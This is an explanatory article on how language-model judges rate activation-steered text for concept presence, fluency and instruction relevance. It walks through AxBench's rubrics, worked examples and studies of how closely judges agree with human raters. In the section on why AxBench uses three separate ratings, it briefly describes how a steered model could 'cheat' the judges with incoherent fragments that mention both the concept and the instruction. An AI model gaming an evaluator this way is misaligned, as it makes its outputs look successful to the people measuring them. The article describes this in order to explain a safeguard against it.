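# Language-model judges for steered text: rating concept presence, fluency and instruction relevance

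## What steered text is and what the judge is asked

Activation steering, or steering for short, controls a large language model by changing its intermediate calculations while it writes, without changing its weights or the user's prompt. This makes the text lean towards a chosen topic, style or trait, called the target concept. To measure how well this works, researchers usually have a second language model, the judge, rate the text. Much of the evidence on steering, including on whether it works better than asking for the concept in the prompt, consists of these ratings.

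### Adding a carrot vector

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. According to a widely shared hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in the space of these lists. If so, shifting the activations in the direction for carrots should make the model more likely to write about carrots.

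The simplest way to find the direction is by subtraction. A researcher runs the model on a batch of texts about carrots and another batch about other things, records the activations at one layer, averages each batch, and subtracts the second average from the first to get a steering vector, v. While the model answers a new prompt, the researcher replaces each activation h at that layer with h + αv. The number α is the steering strength, and it is hard to choose. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) notes that the intended behaviour does not appear if α is too small, and that the model's performance degrades beyond repair if it is too large.

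Turner, Thiergart and colleagues described an early version of the method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They made a wedding vector from two short prompts, a statement that the speaker talks about weddings constantly and a denial of that statement. Given the opening "I went up to my friend and said", the unsteered model continued with an apology for not being able to help, while the steered model began discussing an episode of "Wedding Season". The best-known case is probably Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that was open to the public for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic had amplified the model's internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought the bridge into most of its replies, for example by suggesting that a user spend ten dollars on driving across it and paying the toll.

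### Three answers to "Tell a story"

Suppose the target concept is "carrot" and the prompt is "Tell a story". Both come from Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, who steered several small and medium-sized models towards 60 everyday concepts and gave them bare prompts of this kind. The three outputs below are invented, though steered models do produce text of each sort. Call the first one the carrot story:

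> Marta had one carrot left in the frozen garden. She meant it for the soup, but the neighbour's mule had not eaten in two days, so she carried it across the road and made do with onions. In spring the neighbour ploughed her field and would not take any money.

The second is the plain story:

> The ferry had stopped for the winter, so Tomas rowed across himself to bring his sister the letter. Halfway over, the wind turned. He reached the far bank after dark, soaked through, and she told him she had read the news that morning in the paper.

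And the third is the carrot loop:

> There was a carrot and the carrot was a carrot. The carrot was a carrot and the carrot was a carrot carrot carrot carrot carrot

Only the carrot story is what the researcher wanted. The plain story answers the prompt well but shows no effect of the steering. The carrot loop is degenerate text, which is broken output such as loops, repeated words or fragments. In a real example, one of the steering methods that Macocco and colleagues tested made a model write "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over.

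If a judge gave each output a single mark for quality, the plain story and the carrot loop might both land in the lower half of the scale. The researcher would learn very little from that, because the story needs more steering strength and the loop needs less. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried a single combined prompt in *AXBENCH*, the benchmark whose judging prompts several later studies have adapted. They found that the judge usually overlooked a missing concept, as in the plain story, as long as the response followed the instruction.

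So researchers ask for separate ratings. The concept score says how clearly the target concept appears in the text, the fluency score how natural and well formed the text is, and the instruction-relevance score how far the text relates to what the user asked for. On a scale from 0 to 2, a careful reader might mark the three outputs like this:

| Output | Concept | Fluency | Instruction relevance |
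|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot story | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Plain story | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Carrot loop | 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |

The loop's concept score is open to argument, since nobody could miss the carrot and yet the text does nothing with it.

Fluency and relevance can differ, although they rise and fall together in this small table. A well-written paragraph on how to store carrots in sand over the winter would be fluent and about carrots, but it would not tell the story the instruction asked for. Strong steering can also produce fluent text that ignores the instruction. When Wu and colleagues steered a model towards positive sentiments and asked it to explain natural selection, one setting produced a fluent passage about picnics and laughter that never mentioned evolution.

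### What happens as the strength goes up

When the steering strength α is zero, the model writes the plain story. As α grows, carrots begin to appear, and there may be a range in which they appear in a story that is still coherent. Beyond that range the text becomes incoherent. The concept score therefore tends to rise with α while the fluency and instruction-relevance scores fall, and the fall is more dependable than the rise.

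Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured how a judge's ratings changed with steering strength for 50 target behaviours, from pirate talk to neuroticism, on the model Llama 3.1 8B. The rating for the target trait rose at low strengths, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and were close to zero at the highest strengths. On AxBench, relevance also fell steadily with strength for every steering method. The concept score rose and then fell when researchers intervened at earlier layers, but more or less kept rising at later layers. The decline at high strength makes sense, at least for traits that need sentences to express them, because the model can no longer form sentences.

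Taimeskhanov and colleagues partly explain why steered text breaks down into loops rather than in some other way. Using a deliberately simplified model in which each concept is just a set of tokens, they prove that as α increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, and that tokens unrelated to the target peak earlier than related ones. In the carrot case, "soil", "peel" and "orange" would all gain on the unrelated vocabulary over some range of α, which leaves enough variety to write with. At higher α, most of these would fade as well, until nearly all the probability is on a handful of tokens. The theorem does not carry over directly to real concepts, which are not tidy sets of words, but they also saw the same rise and fall in practical language models.

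*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) gives a complementary explanation. The added vector can push activations outside the range the model has learned to turn into fluent text, and the drift may get worse as the intervention accumulates from token to token. In both explanations, the same vector that brings in the concept also damages the text, so a high concept score alone is weak evidence that the steering worked well.

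### Why a model does the rating

A judge is a language model that researchers prompt to rate another model's text. The rubric is the part of the prompt that defines what to rate and what each score means. To rate concept presence, the judge receives the word "carrot", the text, and a rubric that assigns 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it appears minimally or awkwardly, and 2 if the text fully incorporates it. To rate instruction relevance, it receives the prompt "Tell a story" instead of the concept. To rate fluency, it needs only the text.

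Turner and colleagues used a simpler measure to check their wedding vector, counting nine words including "bride", "groom" and "honeymoon". Counting words works for weddings, but not for the AxBench concept "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", which a text can express without any particular word. For a set of other topics, Turner and colleagues already had GPT-3.5 decide whether the output was on topic.

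Fluency is also hard to measure with a formula. Many steering studies have used perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds a text more predictable. They assumed that fluent text is fairly predictable, but text stuck in a loop is extremely predictable too. When Macocco and colleagues computed the perplexity of several texts about carrots, one that repeated "carrots are carrot" scored 4.29, better than a sound sentence about carrots and vitamin A, which scored 5.15. Across all their experiments, perplexity did not correlate with the judge's fluency scores.

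People do rate small samples of steered text, but large evaluations produce too many outputs to rate by hand. For one steering method at one layer of one model, AxBench uses 500 concepts, 10 instructions per concept and 14 steering factors (the multipliers that set the steering strength). This produces 70,000 outputs and, at three ratings each, 210,000 ratings. At half a minute per rating, one person would need 1,750 hours. The AxBench judge, GPT-4o-mini, cost $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written. If each rating takes roughly 400 tokens of reading and 150 of writing, all the ratings together cost about $30.

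Human ratings are scarce in this literature. Macocco and colleagues rated 1,200 outputs for the main part of their check, while the judge rated hundreds of thousands. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, recruited 23 people, who rated 296 outputs. One annotator scored 50 outputs for *MetaSteer* (2026). Samples of this size can show whether a judge broadly agrees with people, which varies by the kind of rating, but they give little evidence about where the judge goes wrong.

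### Prompting and fine-tuning as baselines

Steering has two established alternatives, prompting and fine-tuning, and most studies score all three with the same judge. In prompting, the researcher puts an instruction such as "You should focus on the topic of carrots" in front of a request such as "Tell a story". Fine-tuning trains the model further. Macocco and colleagues trained their models on 400 sentences about each concept using LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that learns a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Prompting has no setting for adjusting a concept's strength by degrees, and fine-tuning needs a training run. Much of steering's appeal is that it allows gradual adjustment and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

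However, it has mostly scored worse on the ratings. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods. The figures below are for the small model Gemma-2-2B-it with English prompts and show the change in each 0–2 score relative to the same model without steering. DiffMean is the subtraction recipe described above. A-PSR is a recent and much more elaborate method that learns its direction from data and varies the steering strength from token to token.

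| Method | Concept | Instruction relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | +0.96 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | +1.08 | −0.30 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | +1.31 | −0.48 | −0.07 |
| DiffMean | +0.31 | −0.27 | −0.26 |

DiffMean loses nearly as much relevance and fluency as it gains in concept presence. A-PSR scores higher than prompting on concept presence but loses over four times as much relevance. Yang and colleagues measured a wider set of side effects, such as lost ability in mathematics, and found no steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage. The ranking varies by task. Macocco and colleagues found that steering did better than both alternatives when the aim was to remove toxic language.

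A judge produced every score in the table, but the kind of text it read differed between rows. A model prompted to write about carrots writes much as it usually does. A steered model can fail in ways that ordinary chatbots seldom do, such as repeating itself in loops, stringing together loosely related words, or writing sentences that make sense individually but don't form a coherent passage. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss of coherence under steering could not be predicted from declines in the model's knowledge or fluency, and concluded that conventional benchmarks would miss it. If a judge misreads such text, its errors will mainly affect the steering methods' scores and could bias the comparison for or against them.

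The usual defence of language-model judges rests on their ratings of ordinary chatbot answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that strong models agreed with human preferences between such answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. That result doesn't show that a judge can handle steered text such as the carrot loop. Even between kinds of ordinary text, good performance transfers poorly. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three standard benchmarks, none made of steered text. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on the benchmark built from chat answers and twentieth on another that tests for objectively correct answers.

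## How AxBench collects its three ratings

Wu and colleagues wrote the judging prompts for AxBench, and Yang and colleagues, among others, reused them. A good part of the evidence on steering therefore depends on the exact wording of those prompts. The procedure around the prompts also matters because it determines which texts the judge reads.

### A concept and ten instructions

The procedure starts with a short description of the target concept. Wu and colleagues took their 500 descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues the features of sparse autoencoders. These networks split a model's activations into thousands of separate features, each of which ideally represents one recognisable concept. The descriptions summarise the text a feature responds to, so they are longer and more unusual than a simple label like "carrot". Examples include "References to rental services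 and associated equipment" and "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts". Depending on the model and layer, between 63% and 72% of the concepts concern ordinary text. Most of the others concern computer code, and fewer than a tenth concern mathematics.

Some concept descriptions are much more specific than others. Anyone who knows C++ can tell whether a passage contains C++ data types and function definitions. But another of the benchmark's concepts, "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", fits almost any paragraph of prose, and the judge receives no sample text showing what the label originally referred to.

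Wu and colleagues pair each concept with ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests for testing chatbots. The instructions need not relate to the concept. For instance, the examples in their appendix combine the concept of positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences with a request to explain natural selection. Such an explanation has no obvious place for an enjoyable experience, so a model has to find a way to join the two to earn full marks for both the concept and the instruction.

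AxBench pushes models towards the concept before anyone adjusts a steering strength. For the prompting baseline, Wu and colleagues have a language model write the prompt, and they tell it that answers should refer to the concept even where this doesn't directly answer the question. They also ask that the example responses from which many of the other methods learn relate to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". Some loss of relevance and coherence may therefore come from these requests rather than from steering itself.

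### The text that reaches the judge

The steered model writes up to 128 tokens, or about a hundred words, and often stops mid-sentence. It samples at temperature 1.0, which means it draws each token at random according to its own probabilities. At temperature 0, it would always choose the most probable token.

Many steering studies also penalise tokens that have already appeared, which suppresses loops. Wu and colleagues left this penalty out to match how people ordinarily use language models. That seems the right choice for a benchmark meant to show what steering damages, since a penalty would have removed many such loops before the judge could mark them down.

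The 128-token limit probably makes steering look better than it would on longer outputs. *A Coin Flip Per Token* suggests that the damage from steering may accumulate from token to token. If it does, some outputs that seem coherent after a hundred words would have become incoherent by five hundred.

Wu and colleagues test each method with adjustable strength at 14 steering factors, from 0.2 to 5, and divide the instructions into two halves. According to the documentation for their published code, a researcher picks the best factor using the results from one half, then scores the method on the other. The highest of 14 noisy averages is probably due partly to luck, and scoring on new instructions removes that advantage. The second half contains five instructions for each of 500 concepts, so a method's final score at one layer of one model comes from 2,500 outputs.

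Yang and colleagues chose each method's factor on the full set of English prompts, with no instructions held out, and acknowledge that their results on those prompts may be somewhat optimistic. This would favor the adjustable methods over prompting, which has no factor to choose, so it can't explain why steering came out worse in their comparison.

### Three separate calls

Wu and colleagues call the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini three times for each output, with a different prompt for each rating. The concept prompt contains the concept and the output, the instruction-relevance prompt contains the instruction and the output, and the fluency prompt contains only the output.

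The prompts don't tell the judge which method produced the text, how strong the steering was, or how the unsteered model answered the same instruction. They also leave out the scores from the other two calls. Xenos and colleagues, who reuse the prompts with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the judge, note that this keeps each rating from depending on the others. For example, a low fluency score can't affect the concept score, as it might if a human reader rated both.

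Because of this separation, the judge cannot tell whether the steering added the concept or the instruction called for it. An unsteered answer to "How do I store carrots?" would deserve full marks for the concept of carrots. Yang and colleagues deal with this by subtracting the unsteered model's score on the same prompts. A related problem affects fluency when an instruction asks for a shopping list or a few lines of code, because the judge has to rate the result without seeing the request.

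All three prompts call the output a "sentence fragment", even when it runs to several paragraphs with headings. Presumably Wu and colleagues chose the phrase so that the judge would not penalise a text for being cut off by the 128-token limit. It could also make the judge more lenient in general, since readers expect less of a fragment than of a finished text.

In each call, the judge writes a short explanation and then gives its score in the form "Rating: 1", which a script can extract. The prompts define the scores 0, 1 and 2 in words but include no worked examples of texts that deserve them.

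Wu and colleagues also ran the judge at temperature 1.0, so the same output can get a 1 on one occasion and a 2 on the next. These random errors mostly cancel in an average over 2,500 outputs, but they matter to anyone who reads individual ratings. Yang and colleagues ran the same judge model at temperature 0. That removes most of the random variation but doesn't make the ratings more accurate, because a judge that rates a text wrongly at temperature 0 is likely to repeat the error every time.

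### What a 0, a 1 and a 2 mean

The three rubrics define their scores roughly as follows.

| Score | Concept | Instruction relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent | Unrelated to the instruction | Highly unnatural, for instance incomprehensible or repetitive |
| 1 | Present, but only minimally or awkwardly | Related in topic, but only minimally or indirectly | Somewhat fluent, with noticeable errors or awkward phrasing |
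| 2 | More fully, effectively and naturally worked in | More clearly and directly related | Fluent and almost perfect |

Each prompt also lists what the judge should ignore, which affects the scores as much as the definitions do. For the concept score, the judge must disregard grammar and logical coherence. The carrot loop would then get full marks, except that a 2 also requires the concept to fit in naturally, which is hard to judge without considering grammar and coherence.

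AxBench calls its instruction-relevance rating the instruct score, but the rating is narrower than that name might suggest. The judge considers only whether the text is related to the instruction in topic, regardless of grammar, coherence or informativeness. It doesn't have to decide whether the text does what the user asked or whether it is true, so an essay that got natural selection exactly backwards would still deserve a 2. The rubric is hard to apply to an instruction such as "Tell a story", which names no topic. A paragraph on storing carrots in sand clearly isn't a story, but it is hard to say whether it is off topic.

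For the fluency score, the judge must look for unnatural phrasing, awkward transitions, grammatical errors and repetitive structures. It should ignore completeness, relevance, informativeness and "coherence with any broader context". The carrot loop clearly scores 0 under this rubric, because repetition is one of Wu and colleagues' two examples of highly unnatural text.

All three prompts exclude coherence from the rating, although the fluency prompt excludes it only in relation to a broader context. A text whose sentences are individually well formed but don't make sense together could lose a point for awkward transitions. The rubrics contain no other instruction to mark it down.

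### Why the judge explains first and rates three times

Wu and colleagues report that, in their own trials, asking for an explanation before the score worked significantly better than asking for the score alone, but they give no figures. The finding is plausible because language models write token by token. If the judge has just listed the references to carrots in a text, it can use that list when it writes the score. An explanation written after the score could not affect it.

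AxBench collects its three ratings in separate calls mainly because, under a single combined prompt, a response that followed the instruction could score well without containing the concept. The concept prompt leaves out the instruction, so following it can't raise the concept rating. The judge must give a 0 if it doesn't find the concept in the text.

The fluency score guards against a different failure. Wu and colleagues were concerned that a model could "cheat" by producing fragments that relate to both the concept and the instruction but make no sense to a human reader. In the carrot example, such an output might be "once upon carrot, story of the carrot, the end carrot". It mentions carrots and has something to do with stories, and the other two prompts include instructions to disregard its grammar, so only the fluency prompt covers what is wrong with it.

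Wu and colleagues call this arrangement a "ternary scoring system" and describe it as crucial for getting faithful and stable scores. "Ternary" appears to refer to the three separate ratings rather than the three-level scale, because the next sentence of their paper illustrates the point with the failure of the single combined prompt. If so, the remark is no evidence that a scale from 0 to 2 works better than one from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 10. Yang and colleagues, however, use the phrase "ternary scoring scheme" in connection with the scores 0, 1 and 2.

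The case for these design choices therefore rests largely on unpublished trials.

### Six answers about natural selection

Wu and colleagues combine each output's concept (C), instruction-relevance (I) and fluency (F) scores into a single number by taking their harmonic mean, 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F). The result is zero if any score is zero.

The AxBench appendix illustrates this scoring with six outputs, chosen to show successes and common failures. All six come from Gemma-2-9B-it and answer the natural selection instruction, with positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences as the target concept. One method in the table, the supervised steering vector, is trained on example responses instead of computed by subtraction. Another, ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues developed, also learns a direction from examples, but it is trained to detect the concept as well as produce it. The table's last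 column applies the formula to the printed ratings.

| Method and steering factor | What the model wrote | Concept | Instruction relevance | Fluency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Nature as a sculptor, with birds' beaks as the example | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder, 4.0 | A glowing report on natural selection as an event | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| ReFT-r1, 1.0 | Colourful birds in a meadow at sunset | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
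| ReFT-r1, 0.2 | A comparison with a playground, then a list of principles | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ReFT-r1, 1.2 | Sun, laughter and picnics | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Supervised steering vector, 0.2 | Common words in no order | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prompted answer is reasonable popular science. It calls nature's tinkering fascinating, then explains that birds whose beaks suit the available food have more offspring, which makes those beaks more common. The tone is warm, but the text doesn't describe anyone enjoying anything, so a concept score of 1 seems fair.

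The sparse-autoencoder answer is much stranger. It begins by calling natural selection "a resounding success", then praises the energy and enthusiasm of everyone involved, including the "attendees". Some of its headings, such as "Variation" and "Adaptability", could belong to a real explanation, but the text under them reads like a company newsletter about a conference. The relevance score of 1 fits the rubric, and so does the 2 for fluency, because the sentences are well written. The concept score of 1 seems a little low for a text that is cheerful throughout.

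The newsletter scores lower than the prompted answer only on instruction relevance, by one point, which gives it a combined score of 1.2 against 1.5. Most readers would probably put them further apart. The newsletter is nonsense as an account of natural selection, which none of the three rubrics measures.

The next two outputs show the same method at different strengths. At a factor of 1.0, ReFT-r1 produced a lyrical description of a meadow, which mentions natural selection in its title and praises evolution towards the end but explains neither. At 0.2 it produced a proper explanation, using the example of children with different skills in a playground. Wu and colleagues present this second text as a failure to inject the concept, which is consistent with its scores of 0 for concept and 2 for relevance. Its fluency score of 1 is harder to understand, because the text reads about as smoothly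 as the newsletter. The score may reflect the numbered list, which breaks off just after the second number, or it may be due to chance. The appendix gives the ratings without the judge's explanations.

The fifth output is the passage about picnics and laughter. Its caption describes it as a case of strong steering that leads to "fluent but irrelevant responses", so one would expect a high concept score, a relevance score of 0, and a fluency score of 1 or 2. In the January 2025 version of the paper, however, the ratings are 0 for concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, exactly as for the playground text just before it. These ratings contradict both the caption and the passage. The score for the concept of enjoyable experiences is 0, although the text is full of sunshine, music and happy friends, and the relevance score is the highest possible, although the text mentions neither evolution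 nor species.

The judge could have made both mistakes, but a copying error in the appendix seems more likely, because two such large errors would be unlikely to match the preceding sample's ratings by chance. The combined score would be zero in either case, because the correct relevance rating is 0. Until someone reruns the judge on the passage, these ratings are poor evidence of how it treats fluent text that ignores the instruction.

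The supervised steering vector produced gibberish, a string of pronouns, conjunctions and misplaced commas with occasional phrases such as "a good time", "the music" and "our friends". The judge gave it 1 for concept presence and 0 for both fluency and instruction relevance. Wu and colleagues added the fluency score for cases much like this one, although here the relevance score would also have revealed the problem.

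The gibberish appeared at a steering factor of 0.2, where ReFT-r1 had shown hardly any effect, while steering with the sparse autoencoder still produced clean sentences at 4.0. The same factor evidently has very different effects in different methods, so a fair comparison has to choose it separately for each one. Small changes in the factor can also matter. With ReFT-r1, raising it from 1.0 to 1.2 changed the output from a vague tribute to evolution into text about a picnic.

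## How closely judges agree with human raters

The most direct way to test a judge is to have people rate some of the same outputs and compare the ratings. A few research groups have done this for steered text, on samples of a few dozen to about 1,200 outputs. They report agreement using different statistics, so a 0.58 in one paper can mean closer agreement than a 0.62 in another.

### Exact agreement, correlation and kappa

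The simplest statistic is exact agreement, the share of outputs to which the judge and the person give the same score. It overstates how well the judge rates when most outputs deserve the same score. Suppose people give a fluency score of 2 to 90 outputs out of 100 and a 1 to the other ten. A judge that gave every output a 2 without reading it would agree with them 90% of the time.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. It ignores any constant difference between the raters, so a judge that always scored one point above the human rater would have a correlation of 1. Spearman correlation works the same way but uses the rank order of the ratings instead of their values.

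Linear weighted kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. To calculate it, a researcher takes the gap in points between the two ratings of each output and averages these gaps, which gives the observed disagreement. The next step is to imagine shuffling the judge's ratings at random among the outputs and to work out the average gap that would result. This is the disagreement expected by chance, and the formula compares the two:

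kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means that the two sets of ratings are identical, and a kappa of 0 means that they agree no more than they would if one set were shuffled. Linear weights count a gap of two points twice as much as a gap of one. Some studies use quadratic weights, which count a two-point gap four times as much and usually give a higher kappa for the same ratings.

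The three statistics can diverge widely. Each row below is an invented comparison over 100 outputs.

| People's ratings | Judge's ratings | Exact agreement | Pearson | Linear weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 twos, 10 ones | A 2 every time | 90% | Undefined | 0 |
| 50 zeros, 50 ones | One point higher every time | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 50 zeros, 50 twos | The same, except for a 1 on five of the zeros and five of the twos | 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

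The judges in the first and last rows match human ratings equally often, and both differ from them by a tenth of a point on average. The first judge gives every text the same rating, so shuffling its ratings would change nothing and its kappa is 0. Shuffling the last judge's ratings would raise its average difference from the human ratings to a full point.

It also matters whether a correlation compares individual outputs or averages. Macocco and colleagues compared their judge's concept scores with an automatic measure that takes little compute. It converts the concept's name and the text into lists of numbers and calculates how similar they are. Across 48 averages, one per combination of model and method, the Spearman correlation was 0.97. The link was much looser for individual outputs. Similarity averaged 0.20 for texts the judge rated 1 and 0.39 for texts it rated 2, with standard deviations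 of 0.13 and 0.15, so the two groups overlapped considerably. Averaging hides most errors on single texts, so there can be many of them even when the correlation between averages is nearly perfect.

### Four comparisons on steered text

Wu and colleagues and Macocco and colleagues both compared their judges with human raters. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did the same in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, which introduces the SteerEval benchmark. *MetaSteer*, which proposes a new steering method, also makes this comparison.

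| Work | Human ratings | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Five people, 30 outputs each | Pearson 0.58 |
| Macocco and colleagues | The paper's authors, 1,200 outputs | Linear weighted kappa 0.779 for concept, 0.620 for fluency, 0.456 for instruction relevance |
| Xu and colleagues | 432 outputs, concept score only | Weighted kappa, reportedly 0.87 |
| *MetaSteer* | One person, 50 outputs | Intraclass correlation, reportedly about 0.70 |

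The last column can't serve as a ranking of the judges. The statistics differ, and so do the texts, the concepts and the people.

### People as the yardstick

Steered text has no set of correct scores to check a judge against. Whether an explanation of natural selection incorporates enjoyable experiences "naturally" is a matter of judgement, and two careful readers may score it differently. If readers often disagree, a judge can't match all of them, so researchers usually compare its agreement with people to how well people agree with one another on the same kind of text.

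According to an appendix in Yang and colleagues' study, five people scored steered outputs for the AxBench check. The outputs came from six methods, all applied at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The Pearson correlation was 0.57 among the people and 0.58 between the people and the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Yang and colleagues conclude that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and cite this to support using the same judge.

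The figures support that conclusion, but a correlation of 0.57 between people is a low standard. Suppose each person's rating is a shared consensus plus personal noise, and the noise is equally large for everyone. Each person would then correlate with the consensus at the square root of 0.57, or about 0.75, so a judge that always gave the consensus rating would correlate with any one person at about 0.75. AxBench's judge achieved 0.58, well below that. On the same assumption, it correlates with the consensus at about 0.77, roughly the same as a typical rater. The average of all five people's ratings would correlate with the consensus at about 0.93.

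A judge that is only as good as one typical rater is also less useful than a person who is. If many people shared the work of rating 2,500 outputs, their individual quirks would largely cancel out in the average. A single judge rates all 2,500, so if it scores texts that break off mid-sentence too low, it will do so for nearly all of them, and averaging won't remove the error.

The AxBench sample was also small. A correlation among the five people can only be calculated from outputs that more than one of them rated, so they may well have scored the same 30. For a correlation of 0.58 over 30 outputs, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.78. Pooling five people's ratings narrows this somewhat, but there are still only 30 texts, or about five for each method. Yang and colleagues also give a single overall correlation rather than one for each kind of rating, so the judge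 could have reached 0.58 by rating concepts well and fluency badly, or the other way round.

Yang and colleagues then use the judge on a much wider range of text. They test 23 methods, several of them first published in 2026, on the smaller Gemma-2-2B as well as the 9B model. They also have the judge rate answers to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, whereas AxBench's instructions are in English. Their concept prompt differs slightly from AxBench's, since a score of 2 no longer requires the concept to fit in naturally. The judge may work well in all these cases, but thirty outputs per person, from six methods on one model, are weak evidence that it does.

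### The 1,200 outputs

The check by Macocco and colleagues is much larger and reports each rating separately. They drew 1,200 outputs at random from all their experiments on adding a concept, and each of the paper's six authors rated about 200 of them. The raters followed the same instructions as the judge, OLMo2-32B, and did not know which model or method had produced a text. They also rated 200 outputs from a separate experiment on removing toxic language, in which the judge scored how free of toxicity the text was.

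| Rating | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart | Exact agreement | Linear weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 992 | 141 | 55 | 83.5% | 0.779 |
| Fluency | 1,004 | 169 | 15 | 84.5% | 0.620 |
| Instruction relevance | 817 | 326 | 45 | 68.8% | 0.456 |
| Freedom from toxicity | 172 | 28 | 0 | 86.0% | 0.856 |

The counts in each of the first three rows add up to 1,188 rather than 1,200, and the paper does not explain the difference.

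Macocco and colleagues follow a common convention that calls a kappa above 0.60 "substantial" and one close to 0.80 "very good". They therefore consider the agreement on concept and fluency sufficient and the agreement on instruction relevance less satisfactory. Much of the disagreement on instruction relevance comes from 176 outputs that the judge rated 2 and the authors rated 1.

The judge agreed with the human rater slightly more often on fluency than on concept, and its fluency scores were two points off far less often. The kappa for fluency is still much lower because kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is higher for fluency.

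For the concept score, the ratings differed by one point on 141 outputs and by two points on 55, for a total of 141 + 2 × 55 = 251 points of disagreement, or 0.21 per output. The paper doesn't report the disagreement expected by chance, but it follows from the formula for kappa as 0.21 divided by (1 − 0.779), or about 0.96. The same calculation for the other ratings gives the following figures.

| Rating | Observed disagreement (points per output) | Expected by chance | Observed as a share of expected | Kappa |
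|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Fluency | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Instruction relevance | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

If the judge's concept scores were shuffled among the outputs, they would differ from the human ratings by almost a full point on average. Shuffled fluency scores would differ by less than half a point, because fluency scores are less spread out. A story from an unsteered model usually has no carrots in it, a successfully prompted one has plenty, and the sample contained many of both. But most of the texts were fluent. The average fluency score was close to the maximum of 2 for the instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in following requests and made up half of those tested.

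The low kappa for fluency partly reflects the choice of texts. If the fluency scores had been as spread out as the concept scores, with the same gaps between judge and human scores, kappa would have been about 0.82. The lower figure still matters because, when nearly every text is fluent, a judge can match people 84.5% of the time while missing a fair share of the disfluent texts that a fluency score is meant to identify.

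Most steering studies report average scores over many outputs, and the average gap is more useful than kappa for assessing how accurate those averages are. Over any set of outputs, the judge's average cannot differ from the human average by more than the average gap. In this sample, the judge's average was therefore off by at most 0.21 points for concept, 0.17 for fluency and 0.35 for instruction relevance. The true errors in the concept and fluency averages are probably smaller, because some of the judge's ratings were too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The errors cancel less for instruction relevance, because so many of them go in the same direction.

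### Nearly human on concepts, less so on the rest

The six authors also rated a shared set of 30 further outputs to measure how well people agreed with each other. Their linear weighted kappa was 0.82, averaged over pairs of raters and over the different ratings. Subtracting kappa from 1 gives the remaining disagreement as a share of the disagreement expected by chance. That share was 18% for the people, compared with 22% for the judge on the concept score, 38% on fluency and 54% on instruction relevance.

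On concept presence, the judge agreed with human raters nearly as well as they agreed with each other. Measured by kappa, its disagreement with them was about twice the human level on fluency and three times on instruction relevance. The fluency comparison may understate how well the judge did, because the human figure pools ratings for all three criteria. If people's fluency scores were also bunched near the top, their kappa for fluency was probably below 0.82. Macocco and colleagues don't give human figures for each criterion, and with only 30 shared outputs such figures would be rough.

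This result is less favourable than the one from AxBench, where the judge matched people overall. The human raters may account for the difference, so it doesn't necessarily show that OLMo2-32B is a worse judge than GPT-4o-mini. The raters in AxBench agreed only moderately with each other, which made their level of agreement easier for a judge to match. The six authors, who had worked on the same study and were rating simple concepts such as "carrot", "bicycle" and "purple", agreed closely. A judge of the same quality would therefore look better compared with the AxBench raters than with the six authors.

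Macocco and colleagues also used their own ratings to design the judge's prompt. They had the judge give its score before its explanation, the reverse of the AxBench order, because the resulting scores agreed better with the human ratings. Choosing the better of two prompts on the same data later used to test it makes the agreement look too high, though probably only slightly with two options and about 1,200 outputs.

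### How much of the sample was really steered

A random sample of outputs from a steering study includes a good deal of unsteered text. Macocco and colleagues generated text with four base models, trained only to continue text, and the instruction-tuned version of each. They used six conditions: no intervention, prompting, fine-tuning and three steering methods. About half of the 1,200 sampled outputs should therefore have come from a steered model.

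However, steering barely worked in the instruction-tuned models. Macocco and colleagues describe these models' steered outputs as mostly indistinguishable from their unsteered ones. The visibly changed text came mainly from the base models, which produced about a quarter of the sample, or some 300 outputs. These outputs include the carrot loops, since Macocco and colleagues found a high rate of repetition in this text and applied no penalty to suppress it.

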